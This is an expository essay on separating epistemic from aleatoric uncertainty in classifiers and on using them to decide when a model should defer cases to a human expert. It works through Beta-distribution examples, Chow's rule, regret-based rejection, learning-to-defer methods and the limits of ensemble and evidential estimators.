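# Epistemic uncertainty as a signal for deferral, and how far past accuracy can stand in for it

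## Predictive probability and epistemic uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a predictive model's uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned, and that more data or a better model could remove. It matters when a model shares work with people, because a model that could identify the cases beyond its training could hand those over and answer the rest. However, a model's ordinary output does not show this kind of uncertainty, and measuring it directly is hard. Practitioners therefore often use a cruder measure, the model's past accuracy.

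A hospital might use a classifier to read chest X-rays. A classifier is a model that assigns each input, here an X-ray film, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", whose names are called labels. Many classifiers also return a predictive probability for each label, a single number that already averages over all of the model's uncertainty about the case. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.7, the hospital can act on the prediction or defer, which means passing the film to a radiologist or a stronger model. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025), a survey of such methods, distinguishes deferral from abstention, where the system gives no output. Its opening example is a doctor who faces contradictory test results, holds back a diagnosis, and then orders more tests or consults a colleague.

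Choosing a deferral rule is a separate problem, but every rule needs a signal. The predictive probability is the obvious first candidate because the model already produces it.

### One probability, two states of knowledge

Suppose the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.7 on two films. The first is a routine film of an adult, and the training data included about a thousand like it. The second is of a small child, and the training data included eight like it. Let q be the true rate of pneumonia among films of a given kind. We don't know q for either kind, but we have much more evidence about it for the adult films.

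Statisticians often describe a belief about an unknown rate with a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters that work roughly as counts of successes and failures. Start from a flat belief, Beta(1,1), on which every value of q is equally plausible. Six films with pneumonia and two without turn it into Beta(7,3). If the tally is 699 with and 299 without, it becomes Beta(700,300). The mean of Beta(a,b) is a/(a+b), so both beliefs predict 0.7. Their standard deviations are about 0.138 and 0.014. (A neural network keeps no such tally. The counts are a device for making the amount of evidence exact.)

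Under Beta(7,3), there is a 9% chance that q is below one half, in which case "no pneumonia" would be the better label for the children's films. Under Beta(700,300), that chance is practically zero. If the next ten films of each kind all turn out clear, the prediction drops from 0.7 to 0.35 for the children's films, but only to 0.693 for the adult films.

A short calculation separates the two ingredients. Count pneumonia as 1 and its absence as 0. An outcome with predictive probability p has variance p(1−p), which is 0.21 when p is 0.7. If q were known, the variance would be q(1−q), so the average of that quantity over the belief is what the model expects to remain once it has learned q. That average is E[q] − E[q²]. Since E[q] is p, and E[q²] is p² + Var(q), it equals p(1−p) − Var(q). Rearranged:

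p(1−p) = E[q(1−q)] + Var(q)

The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty, the noise that would remain even with unlimited training data, given the same inputs. The second is the epistemic uncertainty, the spread of the belief about q.

| Belief about q | Predictive probability | Standard deviation of q | Total variance | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(7,3) | 0.7 | 0.138 | 0.21 | 0.191 | 0.019 |
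| Beta(700,300) | 0.7 | 0.014 | 0.21 | 0.2098 | 0.0002 |

The total is the same in both rows because it depends only on p. A rule that uses only the predictive probability must therefore treat the child's film and the adult's film alike. The epistemic term is small in both rows. For any Beta belief, it makes up exactly 1/(a+b+1) of the total, or 1/11 for Beta(7,3) and 1/1,001 for Beta(700,300). Even with only eight relevant examples, most of the variance is noise, so a measure of total uncertainty would obscure the part that further learning could remove.

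In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) base the measure of uncertainty on the decision at stake, defining it as the loss a decision-maker expects after choosing the best action under present beliefs. If the loss is the squared distance between prediction and outcome, this expected loss is the variance. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The entropy version of the split is more common in machine learning. For the two beliefs it gives 0.611 = 0.564 + 0.047 and 0.6109 = 0.6104 + 0.0005 (in natural units), which is much the same result on a different scale.

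In both versions, the estimated noise may differ from the noise that actually remains. The 0.191 is an average over the model's current distribution for q, but the actual figure is 0.25 if the true rate is 0.5 and 0.09 if it is 0.9. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that the corresponding entropy term, computed from finite data, is an estimate that can be badly off, and researchers dispute how far anyone can separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

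### What more data can remove, and what it cannot

Aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks usually describe as irreducible, is irreducible only "given the same inputs", as the definition above specifies. Suppose a blood test divides the adult chest films into two groups. Three quarters of the patients test positive, and 90% of those have pneumonia. The remaining quarter test negative, and 10% of those have it. The overall rate is still 0.7, but the variance is 0.21 for a model given only the film and 0.09 in either group for a model also given the test result. The difference of 0.12 looked like pure chance, and no number of additional films would have reduced it, but adding the test result as an input removed it.

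So the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the model's inputs. Gruber and colleagues (2023) argue more generally, in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, that what counts as reducible depends on what one counts as knowledge. This matters for deferral because uncertainty that the model cannot reduce may be reducible for the person who takes over. A radiologist, for example, may be able to order a blood test whose result the model did not have.

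Ruggieri and Pugnana divide epistemic uncertainty into estimation uncertainty, about the values of a model's parameters, and model uncertainty, about whether the model has the right structure. A model trained on too few films of children has estimation uncertainty, which more films of children would resolve. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a health-care system whose designers dealt with this problem by withholding predictions for patients younger than those in the training data.

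More data does not correct a model of the wrong form. Suppose half the films of adults come from a portable machine and half from a fixed one, the true rates of pneumonia are 0.9 and 0.5, and each film shows which machine produced it. A model whose structure cannot use this difference will settle on 0.7 for all of them. After a thousand films its belief will be about as narrow as Beta(700,300), with an epistemic term of 0.0002, yet it will be wrong by 0.2 on every film. Another million films would narrow the belief without reducing the error. An ideal predictor, which sees the same inputs and knows the true probabilities, would give 0.9 and 0.5.

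That error is epistemic by the definition at the start, because a better model would remove it. But Var(q) does not include it, because Var(q) measures only the uncertainty a model can represent, and this model cannot represent uncertainty about whether one rate is enough. The omission is easy to overlook because of how the field uses the term. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, reports that researchers usually place epistemic uncertainty in the parameters that remain uncertain after training. Under that usage, low epistemic uncertainty is good evidence that the model had enough training data to estimate its parameters, but weak evidence that its answer is right.

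### Origins of the distinction

The objection that a single number is not enough to represent uncertainty is old, but machine learning was late to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. According to *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), uncertainty was long treated as almost a synonym for probability, until practical applications with safety requirements showed that more was needed.

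In *The Probability of Induction* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce describes a bag of black and white beans. Someone has hidden one bean under a thimble, and we must judge its colour by drawing others from the bag, putting each one back. After two draws, one white and one black, the chance that the hidden bean is black seems about even. After a thousand draws, about half of them white, it still seems about even, but we could now bet on the long-run proportion with confidence. Peirce concluded that to express the state of our belief, "not one number but two are requisite", the first being the inferred probability and the second the amount of knowledge behind it. He thought the second number may matter more than the first when we have very little knowledge.

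He was arguing against the view that probability is simply a degree of belief, reached by adding up the arguments on each side. On that view, drawing twenty black beans in a row gives twenty arguments for black, and drawing 1,010 black beans and 990 white ones gives a net twenty as well. The rule therefore leads to the same confidence in both cases, though any sensible person would call the chances even in the second.

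The economist John Maynard Keynes made the same point in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), where he called the amount of relevant evidence behind a judgement its "weight". New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. He compared two urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers; the proportions in the other are unknown, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but the weight is greater for the first. In a Beta belief, a/(a+b) corresponds to the probability and a+b corresponds roughly to the weight. The only earlier writers Keynes knew to have explicitly raised the question were Meinong and Nitsche, not Peirce.

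He also saw that spread can grow as weight increases. Evidence that rules out the middle values of a quantity and leaves the extremes adds weight but widens the range of likely error. The same can happen with Beta beliefs. Someone who holds Beta(9,1) and then sees one failure moves to Beta(9,2), and the variance of q rises from 0.008 to 0.012. Var(q) is therefore not a simple count of the evidence, because a surprising observation can raise it.

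Keynes doubted that the theory of weight had much practical significance, and he could not think of a clear example in which weight ought to change a decision. He did allow that when knowledge is slight but can be increased, the best action is often to get more of it, though he saw no principle for when to stop. Deferral fits that description rather well. The hospital pays for a radiologist's time to bring more knowledge to the case, and it has to decide when that is worth the money.

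Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, drew the distinction that economists still use between "risk", where the chances can be measured, and "uncertainty", where they cannot. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his works faces uncertainty, because there is no adequate class of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. Knight's uncertainty is therefore more extreme than the epistemic term in the table. Beta(7,3) quantifies ignorance, so he would probably have considered it closer to risk. A film unlike anything in the training data is a better match for his uncertainty, because there are no similar cases to count.

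Knight made two other remarks in the book that bear directly on deferral. He observed that a manufacturer estimates both the outcome and how far to trust that estimate, and that what he does depends as much on the second judgement as on the first. Knight also noted that where no class of similar situations is available, people often build one from the same person's judgements across all sorts of situations and look at how those turned out. Practitioners do essentially the same thing when they fall back on a model's past accuracy.

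### Why calibration does not settle the matter

Calibration is the best-known test of a model's past probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among cases to which it gives the same probability, the outcome occurs with about that frequency. For example, about 70% of the chest X-rays to which it gives a 0.7 probability of pneumonia should show pneumonia.

Calibration is valuable, but it does not distinguish the two beliefs. A model might assign a 0.7 probability of pneumonia to each of a thousand films. Half are routine adult films with a true rate very close to 0.7. The other half come from many unfamiliar kinds, whose true rates vary, with some at 0.5 and others at 0.85. If Beta(7,3) correctly describes this variation, the rates in the second half also average 0.7. The hospital should then find roughly 350 cases in each half, and the model would pass a calibration test on either half or on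 both together.

A finer test of the same sort would not help either, because a single outcome from a kind of film with an unknown rate with mean 0.7 has the same distribution as one from a kind whose rate is known to be 0.7. The two cases differ only once there is a second film of the same kind. The chance that two films of one kind both show pneumonia is 0.509 under Beta(7,3) and 0.490 under Beta(700,300). The hospital would need thousands of such pairs to detect this gap from outcomes alone, and it would first have to know which films are of the same kind.

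## Deciding what kind of uncertainty should trigger deferral

Handing a case to a person is worthwhile if that person is likely to do better than the model, by enough to cover the cost of asking. To make this exact, let L_model(x) be the expected loss if the hospital acts on the model's label for case x. Let L_person(x) be the expected loss if the radiologist decides, and let c be the cost of the radiologist's time in the same units. The hospital should defer when

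L_model(x) − L_person(x) > c

This inequality gives a principle for when to stop gathering knowledge, where Keynes saw none, at least when we can estimate every term. L_person(x) is usually the hardest to estimate, because a model's output contains no information about the radiologist. The three main rules for deferral differ in what they substitute for L_person(x).

| Rule | Defer when | Assumption about the person |
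|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | the model's expected loss exceeds a fixed cost ε | expected loss is the same on every case |
| Epistemic rule | the model's conditional regret exceeds a fixed cost δ | expected loss is always the same distance above the ideal predictor's |
| Learning to defer | the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than c | expected loss varies, and past decisions show how |

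The examples below mostly use 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so expected loss is the probability of an error. A hospital that considers a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm would use unequal losses, but the rules keep the same form.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way to trade errors against refusals in pattern-recognition systems that may refuse to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains his approach in terms of losses. A wrong label incurs a loss, a refusal incurs a fixed loss ε, and the system minimizes its average loss by refusing whenever the expected loss from classifying an input exceeds ε. Under 0/1 loss, that expected loss is one minus the highest class probability. With ε at 0.3, the hospital would act on the most probable label if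 its probability was at least 0.7, and the system would refuse to classify the input otherwise.

This model of the problem leaves out what happens to a refused case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, added a decision-maker outside the system's control who settles every case the model defers. They proved that the older objective is a special case of theirs. If the decision-maker's loss is the same number α on every case, α can be added to the penalty for deferring, and minimising either objective is equivalent to minimising the other. In the notation above, ε is L_person + c. A threshold of 0.3 could therefore describe a radiologist who errs on 25% of films and carries a consultation penalty of 0.05, or one who never errs and carries a penalty of 0.3. Both descriptions assume that the radiologist finds every film equally hard, which Madras and colleagues consider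 untrue of decision-makers in general.

Chow's rule also needs the true class probabilities. Franc and Paplham (2025) point out in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* that someone who knows these probabilities faces only aleatoric uncertainty. Practitioners have to use estimates instead, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when those estimates contain errors. The paper proposes separate thresholds for different classes, which gave a better trade-off on remote-sensing images.

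When a model keeps a belief over several hypotheses, Chow's rule is usually applied to its predictive probability. The threshold then limits total uncertainty, both aleatoric and epistemic, so this version of the rule cannot distinguish the child's film from the adult's film in the previous section.

### The epistemic rule

Franc and Paplham wanted a rule that picks out the cases for which the training data was insufficient, and ignores noise that no amount of data would remove. They therefore replaced loss with regret, which is the prediction's loss minus the ideal predictor's loss on the same case. The ideal predictor isn't known exactly, but each hypothesis θ about how labels arise implies one. Averaging the regret over the hypotheses, weighted by their plausibility after training, gives the conditional regret E(x). Deferring carries a fixed penalty δ.

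Their theorem states that the rule with the lowest expected cost has two parts:

- if E(x) ≤ δ, predict the label with the lowest expected loss under the predictive probability;
- if E(x) > δ, defer.

The proof treats the choice of label and the choice of whether to answer separately. Take any fixed set of cases that the model will answer. The ideal predictor's loss on those cases does not depend on which labels the model gives, so minimising regret there is the same as minimising loss. The best labels are therefore the ordinary ones. Now let S be 1 if the model answers case x and 0 if it defers. The expected cost of the case is

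S·E(x) + (1 − S)·δ

which is E(x) for an answer and δ for a deferral. The cheaper option is to answer when E(x) is no greater than δ. Switching from Chow's rule to the epistemic rule thus changes which cases the hospital hands over, but none of the labels on the cases it keeps.

Under 0/1 loss, the conditional regret is

E(x) = E_θ[max_y p(y|x,θ)] − max_y E_θ[p(y|x,θ)]

It is the accuracy to expect from someone who knows which hypothesis is true, minus the accuracy to expect from the model. The first term is the highest class probability under each hypothesis, averaged over the hypotheses. The second is the highest class probability after each class's probability has been averaged over the hypotheses.

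Franc and Paplham also show that conditional regret reproduces two familiar measures of epistemic uncertainty. It equals the variance of the belief under squared loss and the epistemic part of the entropy under logarithmic loss. The values of 0.019 and 0.047 for the child's film in the previous section are therefore its conditional regrets under these two losses. Under 0/1 loss, uncertainty about the rate matters only if it could change the best label, and the same film has a conditional regret of only about 0.013. The best label would change only if the true rate were below one half, which has a 9% chance, and in most of those scenarios the rate would be only slightly below. A hospital with δ at 0.05 would not defer the film, even though the training data held just eight like it.

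In terms of the inequality at the start, δ = g + c corresponds to a person whose expected loss is always a fixed amount g above the ideal predictor's. Unlike the person in Chow's rule, this person makes many mistakes on noisy cases, because the ideal predictor does too, and few on clear ones.

The theorem assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. The earlier model that could not distinguish portable from fixed X-ray machines had an epistemic term of 0.0002, but its actual regret under squared loss was 0.2², or 0.04, on every film. With a threshold of 0.01, it would not have deferred on any of those films. Obtaining a set of hypotheses from a neural network, for example by training several networks for the same task, is also a practical difficulty. Franc and Paplham avoided this difficulty by testing the rule on a simulated problem with an exact solution.

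### Two cases with the same predictive probability

A model gives two films, A and B, the same predictive probability of pneumonia, 0.6. For each film, the model has two equally likely hypotheses.

In case A, both hypotheses give pneumonia a probability of 0.6. The film might show a faint shadow that pneumonia causes six times out of ten, a rate well established from many earlier films. The highest class probability is 0.6 under each hypothesis and is still 0.6 after averaging over them, so the conditional regret is 0.

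In case B, the probability of pneumonia is 0.95 under one hypothesis and 0.25 under the other. Perhaps the shadow is either a sign of pneumonia or a normal feature of a young child's chest, and the model's training data included too few children to determine which. The average is again 0.6. The highest class probability is 0.95 under the first hypothesis and 0.75 (for "no pneumonia") under the second, and these average 0.85. The conditional regret is 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25.

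In both cases the model predicts pneumonia with an estimated 40% chance of being wrong. The ideal predictor would be wrong 40% of the time in A but only 15% in B. What the hospital should do depends on who is available to take over. The table assumes that consulting them costs nothing.

| Person who takes over | Person's error in A | Person's error in B | Cases to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs on 30% of cases, whatever the case | 0.30 | 0.30 | both |
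| Always within 0.1 of the ideal predictor (error taken at that limit) | 0.50 | 0.25 | B only |
| Has a blood test for A, knows no more than the model about B | 0.10 | 0.40 | A only |
| Knows exactly what the model knows | 0.40 | 0.40 | neither |

Chow's rule with ε at 0.3 gives the right decisions for the person in the top row, and the epistemic rule with δ at 0.1 does so for the person in the row below. If the rules were swapped, both would mishandle case A, where the model is wrong 40% of the time. Chow's rule would have the hospital pass the case to the person in the lower row, who may be wrong half the time. The epistemic rule would have the hospital keep the case, even though the person in the top row would be wrong only 30% of the time.

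In the top row, however, if both hypotheses about case A are right, anyone who sees only the film will be wrong at least 40% of the time. A radiologist who errs on only 30% of such films must have information that is not in the film. A hospital that applies Chow's rule in the hope of gaining accuracy on case A is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that its radiologists know something the model was not given.

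### Whether only epistemic uncertainty should count

A simple argument supports ignoring aleatoric uncertainty when the person sees the same inputs as the model. By definition, nobody with those inputs can do better on average than the ideal predictor. Deferral can therefore reduce expected loss by at most the conditional regret, which is the model's expected loss minus the ideal predictor's. Where the regret is zero, as in case A, consultation gains nothing even if c is zero. Where the regret is below c, consultation isn't worthwhile, however good the radiologist is.

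An experiment with image classifiers shows that a rule that ignores this limit can waste deferrals. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied cascades, in which a small model passes some of its inputs to a larger one. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained both models after giving random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the classes. When the small model passed on the images it was least confident about, many of them came from the corrupted classes, where the larger model did equally badly, as in case A. Cascades were more accurate over a wide range of deferral rates when they used rules that had learned to predict the difference in performance between the two models.

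But the argument only sets an upper limit on what deferral can gain. A large conditional regret shows that someone could do much better with the same inputs, but the radiologist on duty may not be that person. If the radiologist has seen as few young children as the model has, and is just as unsure what the shadow means, deferring case B leaves the error at 40% and takes up the radiologist's time. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is very inaccurate on melanomas without pigment and defers any case that might be one. If the doctor is even less accurate on these melanomas, it may be better for the model to answer despite its uncertainty.

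The argument fails altogether when the person has side information, which is relevant information the model does not receive. Suppose a blood test is positive for 62.5% of the patients with films like A, and 90% of those patients have pneumonia. Of the 37.5% who test negative, 10% have it. The overall rate is still 0.6 (0.5625 + 0.0375), so the model's probability was correct. A radiologist with the test result is wrong only 10% of the time, so deferring case A cuts the error by 0.3. Even a perfect reader of the film alone could cut the error in case B by only 0.25.

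Under the epistemic rule, the hospital would never defer case A, because the case's regret is 0 and no threshold is lower than 0. Better estimates of epistemic uncertainty would not help, since 0 is the correct value given the model's inputs. The radiologist, however, has information beyond those inputs.

Side information is common enough that researchers on deferral usually allow for it. Madras and colleagues give their decision-maker extra data that the model doesn't have. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) mentions privacy as one reason a person might have information that a model lacks.

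Even a perfect choice between the model's answer and the person's can leave some of their combined information unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) examines tasks in which each sees only part of the relevant information, and finds that an oracle that picks the right answer whenever either gives it still falls short of what their combined information allows. Suppose, as an artificial example, that a disease is present when exactly one of two signs is present, the four combinations are equally common, and the model sees one sign while the doctor sees the other. If each predicts disease whenever their own sign is present, each is right half the time. The oracle is right 75% of the time, because both predictors are wrong when both signs are present. Someone who saw both signs would always be right, but deferral in the strict sense, where one party's answer replaces the other's, cannot reach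 that accuracy.

### Learning to defer

If the person's error varies from case to case, the hospital can try to estimate it. Madras and colleagues called this learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag showed that, under 0/1 loss with no penalty for consultation, the best possible rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the most probable class, given the model's inputs.

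Because the rule is conditioned on "the model's inputs", it can make use of side information that the model never sees. The model only needs to learn that radiologists have usually been right about films like A, whatever their reasons, so it does not need the blood test.

Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier with one extra output for deferral. For each training case, the loss is the negative logarithm of the output for the true label, plus the negative logarithm of the deferral output if the expert was right. Let a be the probability that the expert is right on a given kind of case. When the loss is at its minimum, each label's output is its true probability divided by 1 + a, and the deferral output is a/(1 + a). For case A and a radiologist who is right 70% of the time, the outputs are 0.353 for pneumonia, 0.235 for no pneumonia and 0.412 for deferral. Deferral has the largest output,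 so the hospital defers to the radiologist.

Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also helps when the model is too simple to handle every case well. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups, where the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. A simple classifier trained alone would compromise between the groups and classify neither well. Trained with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

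Learning to defer to a person requires data about that person. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, note that each training case needs both the person's decision and a true label. For chest X-rays, the label might come from the consensus of three or more radiologists, and the decision from a radiologist outside that group. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, add that existing methods need extensive annotation by every expert and burdensome retraining when the group of experts changes. A hospital with rotating staff would often face this problem. Madras and colleagues are more optimistic, and suggest collecting decisions from many people. Research has found common trends in how people decide, so a model trained on some people's decisions might work with others.

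The benefit can be large when the second decision-maker is a specialist. In another experiment, Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a general image classifier with a larger one trained on every dog image in the ImageNet collection and a varying fraction of the other images. When the larger model was trained on all the other images too, the general model's confidence was nearly as good a guide to when to defer as a comparison of both models' confidence. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, the comparison was clearly better, because it sent pictures of dogs to the specialist, whereas the general model's confidence alone could send puzzling pictures of other things, which the specialist was even less likely to recognise.

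That comparison requires running the specialist on every image, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the specialist's advantage from the general model's output. The network recovered some of the gain. But in a version with 8% of the other images, it could fit its training data closely and then fail on new images, so learned deferral rules have epistemic uncertainty too.

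In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) assess the expert's comparative advantage by reweighting the data. For a model that is already trained, they construct an "ideal distribution" that favours cases on which the model has low loss. They do the same for the expert, and defer a case when its weight in the model's distribution is small relative to its weight in the expert's. One version of the method reproduces the inequality at the start of this section. Another is related to a form of Chow's rule in which the label probabilities are shifted towards labels on which the expert has low loss. Soen and colleagues interpret that form as deferring cases whose labels are "ambiguous in a way that favors the expert".

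This is a better guide than either kind of uncertainty alone. Case A is ambiguous because of noise and case B because of ignorance, and in the third row of the table only A's ambiguity favours deferring to the radiologist. However, the expert in Soen and colleagues' formal analysis is a function of the same inputs as the model. Mozannar and Sontag's version fits a radiologist with a blood test better, because it explicitly includes information the model lacks.

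### When the rules agree

A hospital often has a fixed number of radiologist hours rather than a price for each consultation. It then chooses a coverage, the share of cases the model answers itself, and defers the rest, which are the cases with the highest scores. Two rules that rank the cases in the same order therefore lead to the same decisions. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that ranking by the model's confidence is optimal if it gives the same order as ranking by the model's advantage over the second decision-maker. This condition holds when the second decision-maker has a constant error rate, as in Chow's rule.

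Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that Chow's rule and the epistemic rule are the two ends of one family. Suppose the hospital wants to answer as many cases as possible while keeping both the average loss and the average regret of the answered cases below set limits. The best score for ranking the cases is then

(1 − λ) × aleatoric uncertainty + λ × epistemic uncertainty

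with λ between 1/2 and 1. At 1/2 the two count equally, which gives the same order as total uncertainty. At 1 only epistemic uncertainty counts.

The values in between also suit particular people. When λ is 2/3, for example, the score suits someone whose expected loss is a constant plus half of the aleatoric uncertainty, so noise adds half as much to their loss as to the ideal predictor's. But no value in the range suits the radiologist with the blood test, because none would lead the hospital to defer case A and keep case B. Case A has an aleatoric part of 0.4 and an epistemic part of 0, and case B has 0.15 and 0.25. The two scores are equal when λ is 1/2, and B's is higher for every larger value.

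Paplhám and colleagues also compared expected loss and regret, the two ends of the family, on real images. They approximated the true label probabilities using datasets in which many people had labelled each image. In CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 photographs, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.99. The two ranked images similarly in most of the other datasets as well, so a hospital with data like this would lose little by using the simpler rule.

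The agreement depends on how the models were trained. On datasets from fields such as microscopy and plankton research, the median correlation was 0.95 for networks trained on one label per image. When the networks learned from all the annotators' votes, they came closer to the true probabilities, regret made up a smaller share of their loss, and the median correlation fell to 0.76. On one set of tree images, the correlation fell to 0.52. The choice between Chow's rule and the epistemic rule therefore matters more as a model improves and noise accounts for more of its remaining error. Neither ranking accounts for the person who takes over, so even a correlation of 0.99 is no evidence that either one sends that person the right cases.

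## Estimating epistemic uncertainty from the model itself

The epistemic rule compares several hypotheses about each case, but an ordinary neural network supplies only one. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until its outputs fit the data. The trained network then outputs a single probability for each film. Different weights might fit the training films equally well but give a different answer on an unfamiliar film. The usual estimators of epistemic uncertainty try to recover those other answers and measure how much they differ.

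### Four estimators

An ensemble is the most direct method. The hospital trains several networks on the same films, each with different random starting weights and a different ordering of the films, and runs every new film through all of them. The average of their outputs is the predictive probability, and their disagreement is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Each extra member requires another round of training. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, say that ensembles usually have five to ten members and warn that so few can miss the less common answers. Suppose a fifth of the networks that training could produce would give a certain film a probability of 0.25, and the rest would give it 0.95. There is a 33% chance that five networks would all give 0.95, and an 11% chance that ten would.

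Dropout can produce several answers from one network. Each training step switches off a random share of the network's units, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Practitioners normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on and run the same film through the network fifty times, they get fifty slightly different probabilities, which they can treat as an ensemble. The spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which someone has to choose. With the usual rescaling of the units that stay on, a unit that adds 2 to the network's output contributes a variance of 0.44 if dropout switches off 10% of units, and 4 if it switches off 50%. For given weights, neither figure depends on the number of training films.

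A Bayesian would instead start from a prior distribution over the weights, update it on the training data, and average the predictions over the resulting posterior distribution. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate. The Laplace approximation takes the best weights that training found and fits a bell curve around them. The curve is wider in directions where changing the weights worsens the fit to the training data less. SWAG saves copies of the weights at intervals during training and fits a bell curve to them. The hospital then draws sets of weights from the curve and runs the film through the network with each set.

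The Laplace approximation is worst where data is scarce, as the earlier X-ray tallies show, and those are the cases that matter most for deferral. For the adult films, a bell curve fitted at the peak of the belief has a standard deviation of 0.014, the same as the exact belief, Beta(700,300). For the eight films of children, the curve centres on 0.75 instead of 0.7 and has a standard deviation of 0.153 instead of 0.138. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) observes that the approximation also tends to cover only one of the regions of weights that fit the data well. An ensemble may find several, because its members start training from different weights.

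Evidential networks need no sampling. An evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over probabilities, such as the a and b of a Beta distribution, instead of a single probability. Ideally it would output something like 7 and 3 for the child's film and 700 and 300 for the adult's, so that one run would give both a prediction, a/(a+b), and an amount of evidence, a+b. This takes little compute to run, but the network is hard to train because no training film is labeled with the right value of a+b.

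### Splitting the entropy

Once a method has produced several probabilities for a film, the hospital needs to reduce them to a number. The usual way is the entropy version of the split. For a yes-or-no label with probability p, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. Then

total entropy = average entropy + mutual information

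Total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction. The average of the members' individual entropies estimates the noise. The difference between the two is the mutual information, which measures how much we would expect to learn about the label by finding out which member is right.

Suppose two members are the two hypotheses of case B in the previous section, which give a film probabilities of 0.95 and 0.25. The average probability is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The individual probabilities have entropies of 0.286 and 0.811 bits, which average 0.549. The mutual information is the difference, 0.971 − 0.549 = 0.422 bits.

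| Members' probabilities | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.25 | 0.971 | 0.549 | 0.422 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

In the bottom row, both members could be right about the film, or both could have made the same mistake. For example, if nearly all the training films with a certain type of label in the corner came from a ward full of pneumonia patients, both networks could have learned to rely on the label. They would then agree, and the mutual information would be zero however wrong they were. More members trained on the same films would probably make the same mistake.

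Wimmer and colleagues object to the split on other grounds. The noise is 0.286 bits if the member that gives 0.95 is right and 0.811 bits if the other is right, so the average entropy of 0.549 bits is correct in neither case. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the average is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise, and that it is least trustworthy when epistemic uncertainty is high.

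They also object that mutual information is not largest under complete ignorance. It is 0.279 bits for a flat belief, on which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. It is a full bit for a belief that the rate is exactly 0 or 1, with equal chances, even though this belief rules out nearly every rate. That is awkward if mutual information is supposed to measure how little the model knows, but it seems about right for deferral. Someone who knew the true rate would still be wrong on a quarter of films, on average, under the flat belief, but never under the other, so the hospital gains more by finding such a person for a film of the second kind.

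### One outcome cannot grade a belief

Ordinary classifiers learn probabilities because training compares each prediction with the actual outcome. Under squared error or logarithmic loss, a model minimizes its expected loss by predicting the true probability. An evidential network predicts a distribution over probabilities, so it needs a loss whose expected value is lowest when that distribution is correct.

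The losses in common use draw a probability q from the network's belief, score it against the outcome y, and average over the draws. For squared error, the average is

E[(y − q)²] = (y − E[q])² + Var(q)

Any spread in the belief adds to the loss, whatever the outcome. If a network outputs Beta(7,3) for the child's film, its loss is 0.019 higher than if it treated the rate as exactly 0.7, so training pushes the network towards false certainty.

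Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) turned this into a theorem for repeated tosses of a single coin. They set two requirements for a loss. As data accumulates, the uncertainty in the loss-minimising belief should never rise on average, and should fall at some point. With unlimited data, the belief should settle on the true rate. They proved that no loss averaged in this way meets both requirements if the underlying loss is convex, as squared error and logarithmic loss are. The loss-minimising belief is a single point however few tosses there have been, so its uncertainty is always zero and cannot fall.

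Developers knew that such beliefs come out too narrow, and they usually add a penalty, with a weight λ, for departing from a flat belief. Two further theorems cover this version. The first shows that the best belief is still a single point if λ is too small. The second assumes a loss that has its only minimum at the true probability and changes smoothly nearby, and shows that the belief stays spread out even with unlimited data if λ is too large. There may be values of λ between these two ranges to which neither theorem applies, though Bengs and colleagues expect tighter proofs to narrow the gap.

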